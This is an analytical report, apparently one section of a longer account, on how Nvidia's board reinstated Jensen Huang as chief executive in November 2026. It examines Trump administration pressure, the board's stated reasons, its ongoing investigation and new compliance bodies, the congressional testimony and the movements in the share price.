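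If Trump is right that the directors asked about security themselves, they had been more worried about it than Jones let on. That would explain the weekend's events. They could not defend taking back a man whom US officials linked to a suspected spy, however sorry he was, unless the government said it was safe. With that assurance, they could treat the rest as misconduct for which he had apologized and weigh it against the falling share price. Or they may have already decided to give way and wanted the assurance as protection against lawsuits and criticism. The public evidence fits either explanation.

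### What the administration knew

The assurance had to come from an administration that was divided about Huang. The New York Times reported that Trump helped him despite concerns in his own national security agencies about the affair with a woman whom they believed to be a Chinese intelligence asset. The agencies also believed that the woman was involved in possible smuggling of Nvidia's chips. The spying remains unproven.

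People close to the White House described the same intelligence more favorably. *Jensen Huang's return followed unprecedented intervention by Trump* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials had briefed Trump and Vance, and that the two men saw no evidence that Huang had done anything illegal or jeopardized national security. Curi and colleagues also cite a source who said the two men had seen no evidence of personal wrongdoing. The wording is so similar that both reports may rely on the same person, so the second adds little to the first.

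The two versions can both be true. Intelligence officers worry about what an adversary might have gained through a relationship, while Trump and Vance seem to have asked only whether Huang himself had done wrong. Someone who has done nothing wrong can still be a security risk, because a skilled agent can learn a great deal from them without their knowing.

The Business Times' source also said Trump believed that the government could best protect national security by working closely with Huang. That is a reason to keep Huang under watch, and it would make sense even if Trump had doubts about him. It should therefore not count as evidence that the agencies had no doubts.

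### Vance, Bessent and Lutnick

Vance was the administration's main contact with Huang and the board. The New York Times reported that Trump asked him over the weekend to talk to Huang and "work with Nvidia's board to resolve the situation". Vance spoke privately with Huang, and only a handful of top officials knew about the talks. All of this comes from anonymous sources. Trump said on the record that "J.D. Vance was great", and representatives of Vance and Huang declined to comment to the newspaper.

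It is unclear whether Vance or Huang's side made the first approach. The New York Times reported that Trump sent Vance to Huang, while the Financial Times reported that one of Huang's allies arranged the 45-minute call. These may have been separate conversations, or the ally may have arranged the call after Trump gave the order. If Huang's allies set up the call, Vance was responding to their campaign as well as carrying out the president's wishes.

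The White House chose Vance because he had worked in Silicon Valley before entering politics and had the stature to help the directors overcome their reservations, a person told Madhani and Rugaber anonymously. That person said Vance "stepped up" his involvement over the weekend, which suggests he was already involved. Two of the longest-serving directors, Tench Coxe and Mark Stevens, had made their careers in venture capital, a business Vance knew.

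Vance had his own reasons to want Huang back. Curi and colleagues reported that he and Trump saw Huang as a champion of open models, which they believed would give Americans more control and lower costs than the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had been warning the administration that Nvidia's chips also powered Chinese open models that were catching up with American ones. A source close to Vance said that keeping Huang was the best option for national security. A source close to Rubio, whose memo had helped raise the alarm, called the outcome a "big win" for Vance.

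Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made the strongest public case against Huang's return, but he softened his position on Sunday 22 November, according to Curi and colleagues. Madhani and Rugaber list him and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick among the advisers who helped persuade the board. They do not say what either man told the directors, or identify the source for this account. Bessent may only have stopped objecting, but even that would have reassured directors who had worried that the Treasury would fight them.

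Lutnick's department administers the export controls that Nvidia has to obey, and Bessent had criticized him on television for failing to act over the chips going to China. If Lutnick did lobby the directors, they were hearing from the official whose staff could tighten or loosen the rules on Nvidia's products. He would not have needed to threaten them to be taken seriously, and no report says that he did.

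### Whether Trump joined the board meeting

On Sunday evening, Trump either joined the board's meeting by phone or had someone represent him. CBS News' *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia board and "convinced them"* and several other outlets based their accounts on the CNBC interview but drew different conclusions.

| Account | What it reports | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mollman | Trump dialed into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return | The news site Semafor, citing one unnamed person |
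| Curi and colleagues | Trump called into the Sunday night meeting | What Trump told CNBC |
| CBS News | Trump made a call to the board | The CNBC interview |
| The Business Times | Trump spoke to the board over the weekend, "directly and indirectly" | The CNBC interview |
| Gioino | Trump was "represented" at the meeting and did not say whether he dialed in | The CNBC interview |
| Basu | Trump joined Sunday's meeting by phone | No source given |

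Trump clearly spoke to directors. "I spoke to them, let me put it that way," he told CNBC. "And I convinced them." The evidence that he joined the meeting itself is weaker. He said that he was "represented", which usually means that another person spoke for him, and he would not tell the interviewer who that was. Semafor's anonymous source is the only clear evidence for the dial-in that does not depend on interpreting the interview. He may have called some directors beforehand and also joined the meeting.

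A director who takes a call from the president on Saturday can think it over, consult the company's lawyers and discuss it with colleagues. If the president is on the line during the meeting, all ten directors hear him just before they vote, and anyone who disagrees may have to do so in front of him. Boards normally ask outsiders to leave before they deliberate. Nobody has said whether Trump, if he did call, hung up before the directors began deliberating.

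Accounts also differ on his tone. Tangermann's headline describes him as chastising the directors, while Mollman, drawing on the same Semafor report, writes only that he argued for Huang. In the interview, Trump praised the directors for having "the courage to do the right thing". He also said that the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do", according to Basu, and presented this as a success.

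According to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*, administration officials spent the weekend planning strategy and offering the company assurances. Trump published his appeal to the board on Sunday, a few hours before the directors met, and spoke with Huang that night. The board met late in the evening and voted before finishing its own investigation. Nvidia announced the result on Monday.

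## 23 November: the unanimous vote and the board's stated reasons

Nvidia announced Huang's return on Monday 23 November, shortly before the US stock market opened. The board gave three reasons in the company's press release. After meeting Huang, the board was satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead NVIDIA". It was confident, based on what senior US officials had told it, that his return posed "no national security risk". It also believed that his return was best for stockholders, employees, partners and customers.

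Nvidia reported the change to the securities regulator the same day on a Form 8-K, which US public companies use to disclose major events. EconoTimes' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as chief executive* (2026) summarizes that filing and adds no further reason. Companies must report the new chief executive's name and the date the appointment takes effect, but they do not have to explain the choice, so the directors decided which reasons to publish.

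### When the directors voted

The board did not say when it voted. Kahl dates the vote to Sunday 22 November, and Tangermann to that evening. Raw Story's *Nvidia's own execs were kept in the dark* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the matter, that the directors agreed on Sunday afternoon to bring Huang back. The accounts agree on the day, and time zones may explain the difference in the hour, since it is still afternoon in California, where Nvidia is based, when evening begins in Washington. The directors may also have agreed informally in the afternoon and voted formally later.

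How much Trump's last efforts could have mattered depends on when the directors decided. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that he was still calling for Huang's return on Sunday night. If the directors had decided by then, the private talks and assurances of the preceding days had already persuaded them. If they decided only at the evening meeting, which Trump may have joined by phone, he was lobbying them almost until they voted.

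The directors had also waited until morning to announce Huang's exit. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026) shows that they accepted his resignation on Wednesday 11 November, the day before the announcement, so some journalists count eleven days between his departure and his return, and others twelve.

The earlier date also suggests why he may have lost the job. Reports of a second alleged affair, with an employee who reported to Huang, surfaced late that same Wednesday, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pulls off an unlikely comeback* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). Three days before, the directors had expressed confidence in him despite the spying suspicion.

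### The terms of Huang's return

Huang returned as president, chief executive and director, the three positions he had given up. He had no vote in the decision because he was not on the board when it met. His return raised the board's membership from ten to eleven. Colette Kress gave up the interim post and continued as chief financial officer.

Harvey Jones remained chair. Nvidia had had no chair before Huang resigned, so he returned to a board formally led by someone else. This was the only change to his position that the company announced. The directors did not mention a probation period, a pay cut or any rule about his relationships with staff. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, listed the internal controls on him among the questions his return raised. The board may have set conditions privately without telling investors. The compliance measures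 it announced alongside his return apply to the whole company.

The same ten directors who voted unanimously to reinstate Huang had unanimously accepted his resignation twelve days earlier, as Huamani and Chan point out. They may still have disagreed at first about bringing him back. Boards often argue before voting together, because a split over the chief executive would weaken him and worry investors.

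### Candor and ability to lead

A board meets only occasionally and relies on the chief executive to tell it what is happening in the company. If he conceals something important, the directors cannot supervise him, however well he runs the business. They may therefore care more about whether he was honest with them than about the behavior he hid.

When the board said it was satisfied with Huang's candor, it implied that it had once doubted it. It had never said so publicly, and the reason Jones gave on 17 November was Huang's personal behavior. But the headline of a commentary by Tian (2026), *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"*, presents candor as the reason for his exit. If that is right, the directors had a reason for letting him go that they did not tell investors, and the 23 November announcement addressed it. The timing would fit, since directors who learned of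 the second relationship from journalists would have had reason to wonder what else Huang had not told them. None of them has said this happened.

The only evidence the board offered was that it had held "a series of discussions and meetings" with Huang. It did not say how many there were, when they took place or whether all ten directors attended. It also did not say whether the lawyers running its investigation had questioned him, or whether anyone had checked his answers against emails, travel records or other people's recollections.

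Boards have reason to make such checks. McDonald's dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, in 2019 over a consensual relationship with an employee, and let him keep a large severance package after he denied having had others. The next year, a search of his company email found evidence of more relationships, and McDonald's sued to recover the money. There is no public evidence that Huang's answers to his directors were false, but directors can find answers convincing in conversation without having a way to check them.

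The directors said even less about his ability to lead. Few people had questioned his skill at running Nvidia, and the board itself had praised his record when he left. The directors more likely wanted to know whether he could still do the job with his private life in the news, an interview with House committees due on 1 December and a workforce that knew about his relationship with a subordinate. They could judge whether he was composed and determined by talking to him, but to learn whether his managers would still follow him, they needed to ask the managers. According to Raw Story, Nvidia's top executives were uninformed until the last minute.

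### The national security assurance

The board acknowledged that its confidence on security came from the government. It did not claim to have reached that view through its own investigation, which was still running. The directors did not quote any official or say whether they had seen the intelligence behind the suspicion.

Trump disclosed more than they did. Nolan reported that in a social media post on the day of the announcement, Trump wrote that the government had "no reason to believe" that Huang's return posed "any risk" to national security. Huamani and Madhani reported that he also said Attorney General Todd Blanche had confirmed that the government had no evidence of Huang breaking the law. The most specific public account of what Blanche told the president comes from Trump himself, who wanted Huang back.

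These statements describe only what the government knew, and Trump put the same limit on the assurance in his CNBC interview. The board dropped that limit and wrote that the reinstatement "poses no national security risk". It could have written that officials had told it they knew of no risk, which would have been easier to defend if new evidence emerged but less reassuring to customers and investors.

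The assurance was also less of a change than it might seem, because the directors had already said on 8 November that they had "no reason to believe" that national security or company secrets had been compromised. They still accepted Huang's resignation three days later. Either they had become more worried in between, or security had never been their main objection to him.

### Knowing of no risk, clearing someone and declining to prosecute

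Readers could easily have taken the announcement to mean that the government had cleared Huang. The public statements do not go that far.

An official who knows of no risk is describing what the government knows that day. How reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly the agencies have looked. If they have searched for years and found nothing, there is probably little to find, but agencies that have only begun would have little to report whether or not a danger exists.

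No agency has announced that it completed an inquiry and found that the evidence does not support the allegation about Huang. Blanche told reporters earlier in November that the Justice Department had not decided whether the Megaspeed executive was a Chinese spy, and that it was "investigating or looking at it". Huamani and Madhani also reported that the department's criminal investigation of Megaspeed over possible export violations was continuing. Trump had said in the week of the resignation that the FBI was investigating, according to Chan and Ortutay.

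A decision not to prosecute someone would not settle whether that person is a security risk. Federal prosecutors generally bring charges only when they expect to prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt with evidence they can use in court. They may drop a case because the suspect is innocent, because a witness is weak, or because the best evidence is secret and the intelligence agencies will not let a jury see it. The Justice Department has not announced that it considered charges against Huang and decided against them.

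The public record therefore supports the first and weakest of these findings. Trump said the government knew of no security risk from Huang's return and had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Trump evidently did not consider every question about Nvidia settled. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that he urged the company in the same post to continue its "thorough internal investigation" of its compliance with export controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission had also opened a civil inquiry into whether the company's disclosures misled investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Nolan cites.

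None of this is evidence against Huang. Officials do not normally clear people who have not been charged, and the suspicion of spying remains unproven. But the investigation had not ended, so the directors could not treat the government's assurance as its result.

### The interests of stockholders, employees, partners and customers

Jones said the board believed this but gave no evidence for it. He did not mention the share price, the petition or any warning from a customer or supplier. His wording resembles Huang's offer of 17 November, reported by Hanson in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*, to return if the directors thought it in the "best interest of our shareholders, our employees, the company, and America". Jones named partners and customers instead of the company and America, and the security assurance covered the country's interest separately.

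Stockholders soon had the evidence that Jones had left out. Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher on Monday, at $165.57, though they had reached $239.24 in October. Dotson (2026) reported in *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO* that they had fallen almost 33% since Huang's admission earlier in November. Because the gain started from a lower price, an investor who had held the shares throughout would still have been about 11% down. The directors could reasonably have expected some recovery when they voted, but they could not have known its size.

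Employees' interests were more mixed. Thousands of people who identified themselves as Nvidia staff had signed the petition for Huang's return, and many employees presumably owned shares. But a code of conduct also protects employees, and some might be less willing to report a senior manager after seeing the board take back a chief executive who had broken the code. The directors may have considered this and decided the benefits were greater, but they did not tell the staff so.

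The benefit to customers and partners is plausible but harder to check. Elon Musk had warned that suppliers might abandon informal agreements they had made with Huang, and customers placing orders years ahead want to know who will run the company. However, Nvidia had raised its sales forecasts under Kress only six days earlier, so the directors had not been telling investors that business was suffering without Huang.

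### The refusal and the reinstatement compared

The 17 November entries draw on Hanson's account of the earnings call and on the filing about the resignation. The 23 November entries draw on the press release.

| | Refusal, 17 November | Reinstatement, 23 November |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Personal behavior inconsistent with the code of conduct, company standards and cultural norms | Candor and ability to lead, no national security risk, and the interests of stockholders, employees, partners and customers |
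| Wording | The board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO" | The board "voted unanimously to reinstate Mr. Huang" |
| View of Huang | He resigned voluntarily after behaving in a way that did not meet the company's standards | He is "the right person to lead NVIDIA", and the board has "every confidence" in him |
| Succession plan | Kress as interim chief executive during a search for a permanent one | Huang at once, with no mention of the search or of who might eventually follow him |

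The reason for the refusal was vague. Jones had not said which behavior he meant, so it is hard to say what Huang would have needed to explain or put right before he could return. According to Hanson, none of the eight analysts who spoke on the call asked about Huang by name.

Even so, the new reasons mostly do not address the old one. Neither the security assurance nor Huang's ability to lead, which Jones had not disputed, has any bearing on whether he broke the company's rules. The benefit to stockholders might be a good reason to overlook a breach, but it does not show that the breach was minor or never happened.

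Of the board's stated reasons, Huang's candor comes closest to explaining why the directors changed their minds. If he had told them everything about the relationships, they could judge how serious the breach was and whether he was likely to repeat it. A full confession might also persuade them that he accepted the rules. But they would still have had to decide what the breach deserved, and the release contains no such decision and doesn't mention the code of conduct. Dotson noticed that the board had not addressed the affairs. Kahl argues that the directors did not withdraw their assessment of Huang's conduct or explain why it no longer mattered.

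The directors may have had decent reasons for keeping quiet. A detailed statement could have exposed the employee involved to more publicity, and the company's lawyers would probably have advised against describing misconduct while investigations were open. The directors could still have written, without giving details, that they had considered the breach and believed the loss of his job and his apology were a sufficient penalty.

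This omission carries some weight because the Nasdaq stock exchange requires listed companies to disclose when their boards waive the code of conduct for an executive, which means exempting that person from a rule that applies to everyone else. The board did not mention a waiver in the release. It could argue that it didn't need one, because it had enforced the code by accepting Huang's resignation and had then appointed him afresh. That argument is reasonable, but it would be stronger if he had been away for longer than twelve days.

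### The case that the board was consistent

The directors' decisions on both dates can be defended. Jones stated an intention on 17 November, and people may change their intentions when they learn more. After the refusal, the directors received the government's assurance and may also have held some or all of their meetings with Huang. Stanciuc (2026), in *'I can't wait to get back to work'*, follows the board's account that those talks left it satisfied about his candor.

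The directors may also have given weight to Huang's remorse, but his public apology cannot explain the reversal, because they turned him down hours after he made it. He had written on 17 November that he "did not live up to the standards expected of everyone at NVIDIA" and had created problems for the board that he deeply regretted. He may have told the directors something in private that mattered more to them.

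A change in the directors' view of the company's interest explains the timing better. On 17 November they could believe that Nvidia would manage under Kress while they looked for a successor. By the 22nd the shares had fallen sharply and the president was pressing for Huang's return. The directors could have disapproved of his conduct as much as before but concluded that keeping him out would now hurt the company more than taking him back.

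Nvidia is incorporated in Delaware, where the law would allow the directors to reason this way. They must inform themselves properly and act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders. Under the business judgment rule, as Kahl explains, the state's courts do not overturn an informed, disinterested and honest decision merely because it turns out badly. Directors who discover that an earlier decision is damaging the company have no duty to stand by it just to appear consistent. The references in the release to meetings with Huang and advice from the government would help the board argue that it had informed itself before voting.

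This defense depends on a comparison that the directors did not publish. To publish it, they would have had to say that Huang's behavior still fell below the company's standards and that they brought him back because his absence cost too much. Investors could then have judged whether ten days of falling prices justified the choice. Employees would also have learned that the board enforces its code less strictly against a chief executive it cannot easily replace. That may be why the directors preferred to talk about candor and national security.

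## The investigation the board kept open and its new compliance measures

The directors reinstated Huang before they knew what their investigation would find. They had opened it on 8 November, two weeks before the vote, and on 23 November they promised that it would "proceed to conclusion". They had also set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and Nvidia was starting to look for a chief compliance officer. In the first week of December, Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, answered questions in Congress that overlap with those the board's investigators have to settle.

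### The investigative committee

Nvidia's board limited the investigation to the reported foreign intelligence effort aimed at Huang and promised to examine "all available information". A committee of independent directors oversees the investigation, and outside lawyers carry it out. Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney for the Southern District of New York, the federal prosecutor's office in Manhattan, leads the legal team. His firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, is best known for advising boards in takeover fights.

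A company spokesman said Huang would take no part in choosing the lawyers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang*). Huang promised to cooperate when the investigation began, and the board repeated his pledge when it took him back. As chief executive, he can order staff to hand over documents, which he could not have done from outside the company. He is also again in charge of most of the people the lawyers need to question.

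Nvidia has not named the committee's members. Before Kim was hired, people familiar with the inquiry told the Financial Times that Stephen Neal, the lead independent director, would probably lead it. If he does, one of his main witnesses will be Teter. Teter was a partner for 20 years at Cooley, the law firm Neal once ran, according to the activist outlet YAC News' *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (2026).

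The committee is limited to independent directors, which keeps Huang off it. However, all ten of the other directors voted to reinstate him, including every member of the committee.

### What Nvidia has not disclosed

The day after Huang's resignation became public, YAC News pointed out that Nvidia had not disclosed who set the scope of the inquiry, whether it would continue without him, or whether the findings would be published. The board has since addressed only whether the inquiry would continue. In the 23 November press release, it gave no deadline and did not promise to publish anything. Its earlier promise of "further updates as appropriate" did not specify how much it would disclose.

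A company has an ordinary reason to keep such a report private, since it can usually withhold its lawyers' findings from people who sue it and may lose that protection by publishing them. But the board used the investigation to reassure the public that it was taking the matter seriously, and the public cannot judge the investigation without seeing its results.

The investigation's scope matters even more, and accounts of it differ. In *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang's return, sets up oversight committee*, Barua describes an investigation of Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump also spoke of an internal investigation into export controls. The board's statements mention only the intelligence effort aimed at Huang. If the scope is that narrow, Kim could conclude that no spy obtained Nvidia's secrets and never examine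 whether Nvidia had checked Megaspeed properly.

He also might not ask who managed the company's response. Barua relays a Financial Times report that Huang's daughter Madison, a marketing director at Nvidia, helped shape its public answers about Megaspeed. She reportedly kept a senior communications executive out of the group that prepared those answers, while Teter remained in it. These details would matter to an inquiry into how Nvidia handled a suspect customer, but perhaps not to one about foreign spying.

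### The new committee and the compliance chief

The National Security and Export Control Committee oversees trade compliance and national security risks across the company. Its work is ongoing, unlike that of the investigative committee, which has a single matter to resolve. Its members are all independent directors, and Nvidia has not named them either. The committee is hiring a lawyer with national security experience, who will bring in further advisers. Barua dates its creation to 17 November, the day the board refused to take Huang back, so the directors did not design it as a condition of his return.

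The board's nominating and governance committee previously oversaw trade compliance. If the same directors move to the new committee, the main gain will be outside expertise.

The chief compliance officer will be an employee who runs compliance day to day. Until now that work has belonged to Teter, who oversees Nvidia's legal, lobbying and compliance operations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (2026). Those duties conflict, because a lobbyist tries to get export rules loosened while a compliance chief has to stop sales that break them.

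Teter's testimony illustrates the conflict. In early 2026 the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau sent him draft security conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter passed them to Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits, and presented their position to US officials on a call. The bureau chief had asked him to join that call, so this was hardly secret, but the person responsible for keeping Nvidia within the export rules was helping its Chinese customers influence them.

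| | Task | Reports to | What it can do about a sitting chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigative committee | Examine the reported foreign intelligence effort aimed at Huang | The board | Question him, review his records and recommend action |
| National Security and Export Control Committee | Oversee trade compliance and security risks from now on | The board | Challenge his decisions about customers and exports, and raise concerns with the other directors |
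| Chief compliance officer | Run compliance throughout the company | The nominating and governance committee | Take evidence about him to directors without his permission |

The most useful part of the arrangement is probably that the compliance officer reports to the directors, because an officer who reported to Huang would be investigating the person who set their pay. But Nvidia has not said whether Huang will be able to cut the officer's budget or dismiss them. It has also put the officer under one committee and trade compliance under another, so a warning about a suspicious sale may have to go to both.

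Delaware law lets a board give a committee most of its powers, but Nvidia has not announced that either committee can dismiss Huang, so that decision presumably remains with the full board. The directors could remove him as chief executive at any time, but they could not remove him from the board, because Delaware law generally reserves that power for shareholders. They would have to ask him to resign his seat or leave him off the ballot in June.

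### The federal and California investigations

The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring raised concerns, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). At the start of December, news organizations reported that prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia. Sources told ABC News that the subpoenas had arrived "in recent weeks" (*Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe*, 2026), so some may have reached Nvidia before the directors voted.

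Prosecutors are treating Nvidia as a witness. Attorney General Todd Blanche, whom Trump had consulted before backing Huang's return, said on 2 December that the company was cooperating and was "not a target of an investigation" (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes*, 2026). Prosecutors generally call someone a target when they have substantial evidence against that person or company and expect to bring charges. A witness can become a target if the documents incriminate it, and Blanche was referring to the company, not Huang.

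Reuters reported that Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware that the US restricts from China. Megaspeed could lawfully have used the hardware outside China, so the contracts are not evidence of smuggling. Prosecutors also asked about the suspected diversion of products made by the server maker Super Micro Computer, which said Megaspeed had never been its customer.

On 19 November, while Huang was out of office, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served Nvidia with a subpoena in a separate investigation. He wanted to learn whether Nvidia's advanced chips or secrets had ended up in China, and whether the company had deceived its shareholders or the public, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on Nvidia* (2026). Export controls are federal law, so Bonta would probably have to build a case on state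 laws against deception. The question about shareholders overlaps with the federal securities regulator's reported civil inquiry.

As of 1 December, Bonta was still demanding documents. He would continue whether or not Trump pardoned Huang, according to CBS News' *California attorney general says he'll pursue Nvidia probe*. A presidential pardon covers only federal offenses, so it could not end the California inquiry. Nobody has charged Huang with anything.

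### Huang's testimony on 1 December

Huang's House interview went ahead on Tuesday 1 December. The chairs and senior Democrats of the Foreign Affairs Committee and of the select committee on China questioned him under oath and behind closed doors. The session lasted nearly 12 hours and produced a 253-page transcript, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026).

Huang said in his prepared remarks that he did not believe that he had given the former Megaspeed executive confidential company information, or that she was a spy when they dealt with each other. ABC News reported that he also said Nvidia had complied with export laws and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

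That evening, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority published a hostile summary, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). It said Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company, or why it had stopped selling to it. In October he had said publicly that Nvidia "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. Both statements can be true if his staff did the counting, but then he was vouching for results he did not remember.

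The most important item in the summary for the board's investigators is that, at least once while Huang was in China, the Megaspeed executive had unmonitored access to his phone and computer, which held sensitive Nvidia information. This does not prove that she viewed or took anything. But the directors had said on 8 November that they had "no reason to believe" company secrets were compromised, and it is hard to see how they could say so if they knew about this access. If they did not know, Kim has a specific lead that a forensic examination might settle.

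The two chairmen released the transcript on 4 December and accused Huang of "willful blindness" (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). They promised to keep holding him accountable and called for export control legislation before the end of the year. His 138 failures of memory look bad but do not by themselves show that he was hiding anything, because lawyers routinely tell witnesses not to guess under oath, especially during a criminal investigation.

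### Teter's testimony and the Senate hearing

Huang had repeatedly told the lawmakers that Teter was responsible for export compliance and checking customers. Teter faced the same four lawmakers on 2 December, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*.

Teter's most damaging answers concerned Huang. In 2025 Teter learned that Huang and other Nvidia executives had met the Megaspeed executive and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss the Singapore government's investigation of her. He understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to find out what was going on, and he later asked US enforcement officials about their own Megaspeed inquiry. They replied that sharing that information would be "highly unusual". When lawmakers asked whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favor to the Megaspeed executive, Teter said that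 one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

Teter also said he had "personal feelings" about the reinstatement, partly because he believed Huang had withheld information from him. Nine days earlier, the board had said it was satisfied with Huang's candor. Huang may have been franker with the directors than with his lawyer. It is not known whether the directors asked Teter what he thought before they voted.

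Other answers exposed weaknesses that the new compliance chief will inherit. Teter ordered a stop to Megaspeed sales in October 2025, and since November 2026 Nvidia has blocked companies linked to the executive's network. But he indicated that Nvidia might not have told the equipment makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about the sales ban, which would limit its effect. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar said Teter could not give "straight answers" on compliance.

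On 3 December Huang testified again, this time in public before the Senate Banking Committee. NPR called the hearing "blistering" and wrote that it produced similar information. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has agreed to testify to the same committee.

### What the investigators could find, and what the board could do

If Kim finds no sign that anyone obtained Nvidia's secrets, the directors could keep Huang and publish the result, and their decision would look better than it did in November.

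He may instead find that Huang lost information without knowing it. The board could still keep Huang, since being deceived by a skilled agent is not misconduct, but it would need to limit what he carries on his devices and perhaps whom he meets alone. It would also have to correct its statement that his return "poses no national security risk".

Evidence that Huang misled the directors would be much harder to deal with. They reinstated him partly because they believed he had been candid, and they would lose that reason. They could dismiss him, but the shares rose sharply when he returned, and the president has taken credit for his reinstatement. They would also have to admit that they had misjudged him, and shareholders could use the admission in a lawsuit.

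These pressures could affect the investigation before it produces any findings. The directors have reason to prefer a narrow scope and to interpret ambiguous evidence in Huang's favor. Employees who know something damaging about Huang may keep quiet now that he is in charge again. Even if Kim is honest, he can report only on the questions the committee gives him and on what people are willing to tell him.

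There are still good reasons for the arrangement. When a company investigates its own chief executive, the usual safeguard is to have independent directors work with outside lawyers. Nvidia's in-house lawyers could not do it, because they work under Huang and their head is a witness. Kim has a reputation to protect and can search company records without a warrant, although he cannot compel Megaspeed to talk or demand classified intelligence. Congress has also made a whitewash riskier, because anyone can now compare Kim's findings with Huang's sworn testimony.

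By accepting Huang's resignation, the directors have also shown that declaring confidence in him does not bind them to keep him. They continued the investigation even though they could have cited the government's assurances as a reason to close it.

That defends how the board is investigating, but not its decision to reinstate Huang before Kim reported. Kress was already running the company, and the directors had told investors they would not rush the choice of a permanent chief executive. They could have left her in place until then, and they have not explained why they did not wait.

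## After 23 November: did the board decide independently?

Investors were glad that the directors had not waited for their lawyers to report. Nvidia's shares closed at $165.05 on Monday 23 November, 31.48% above Friday's close, according to The Bull's *Nvidia Shares Coming Off Record Day, But What Comes Next?* (2026). But most of the governance scholars whom reporters interviewed that week thought the directors had let other people decide for them.

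### The share price after Huang's return

Figures for Monday's rise differ because the price moved so much during the day. *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang* (Bomey, 2026) reported a jump of more than 30% in early trading. A social media post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia adds $1.1 trillion in a single session, a stock market first* (2026) put the increase in market value at more than $1.1 trillion by 10:32 a.m., which works out at about 36%. By the close, the gain had shrunk to about $952 billion, more than twice the previous record for any listed company, according to 财联社's *美股收盘* (2026), a Chinese market report. The best figure to use is 31.48%, because it compares closing prices.

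Monday's gain did not make up for the losses since Huang left. Nvidia's shares closed at $174 on 11 November, the day before the company announced his resignation, according to Khomyn (2026), in *Why Trump had to have Jensen Huang back atop Nvidia*. By 20 November they had fallen 28%, so they needed to rise 39% to return to $174, and neither a 36% nor a 31.48% rise would have been enough.

The shares fell again on Tuesday 24 November, by 5.86%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound* (2026). The prices for 20 and 24 November in the table are calculated from the reported percentage changes.

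| Date | Nvidia share price | Compared with 11 November |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | $174 | |
| 20 November | about $125.50 | 28% lower |
| 23 November | $165.05 | 5% lower |
| 24 November | about $155.40 | 11% lower |
| 7 December, during trading | about $130 | 25% lower |

The last price comes from a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Nvidia investor sues board for damage caused by rehiring Huang*. By then investors had lost nearly nine-tenths of what they gained on the day of the reinstatement. In those two weeks they had learned of the Justice Department's subpoenas and heard Huang testify. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia board sued by investor for rehiring Jensen Huang after affairs* (2026), Nvidia also said on 4 December it would file its quarterly report late because of material weaknesses in its internal controls, which are gaps in a company's checks that could let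 a serious error into its accounts.

Some of the fall might have happened anyway. Phillips (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang Is Back and Nvidia Just Soared 31%* that, since 2007, companies worth at least $500 billion had gained 20% in a day only six times. After a week the price had dropped in all but one of those cases, but after a year it had risen in all but one.

Monday's rise is strong evidence that investors valued Huang. Joe Tigay, a portfolio manager quoted by 财联社, said that Nvidia's earnings and near-term business would be the same with or without him, but that the shares were a very different investment with him in charge. Investors also seem to have been reacting to more than his skill as a manager. Intel's shares rose 16% the same day and Advanced Micro Devices' rose 7%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). Both companies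 compete with Nvidia, so their shares should have fallen if the only news was that a rival had its best leader back. Investors were probably also relieved that the sell-off might be ending and that the president was willing to step in for the industry.

The rise in the share price cannot show that the directors reached their decision properly. Investors buy shares based on what they expect a company to earn, and they would have bought just as eagerly whatever process the directors had used. Investors did not know what the board had asked Huang or what officials had told it. Judging the directors by the share price would also lead to opposite conclusions on 23 November and 7 December.

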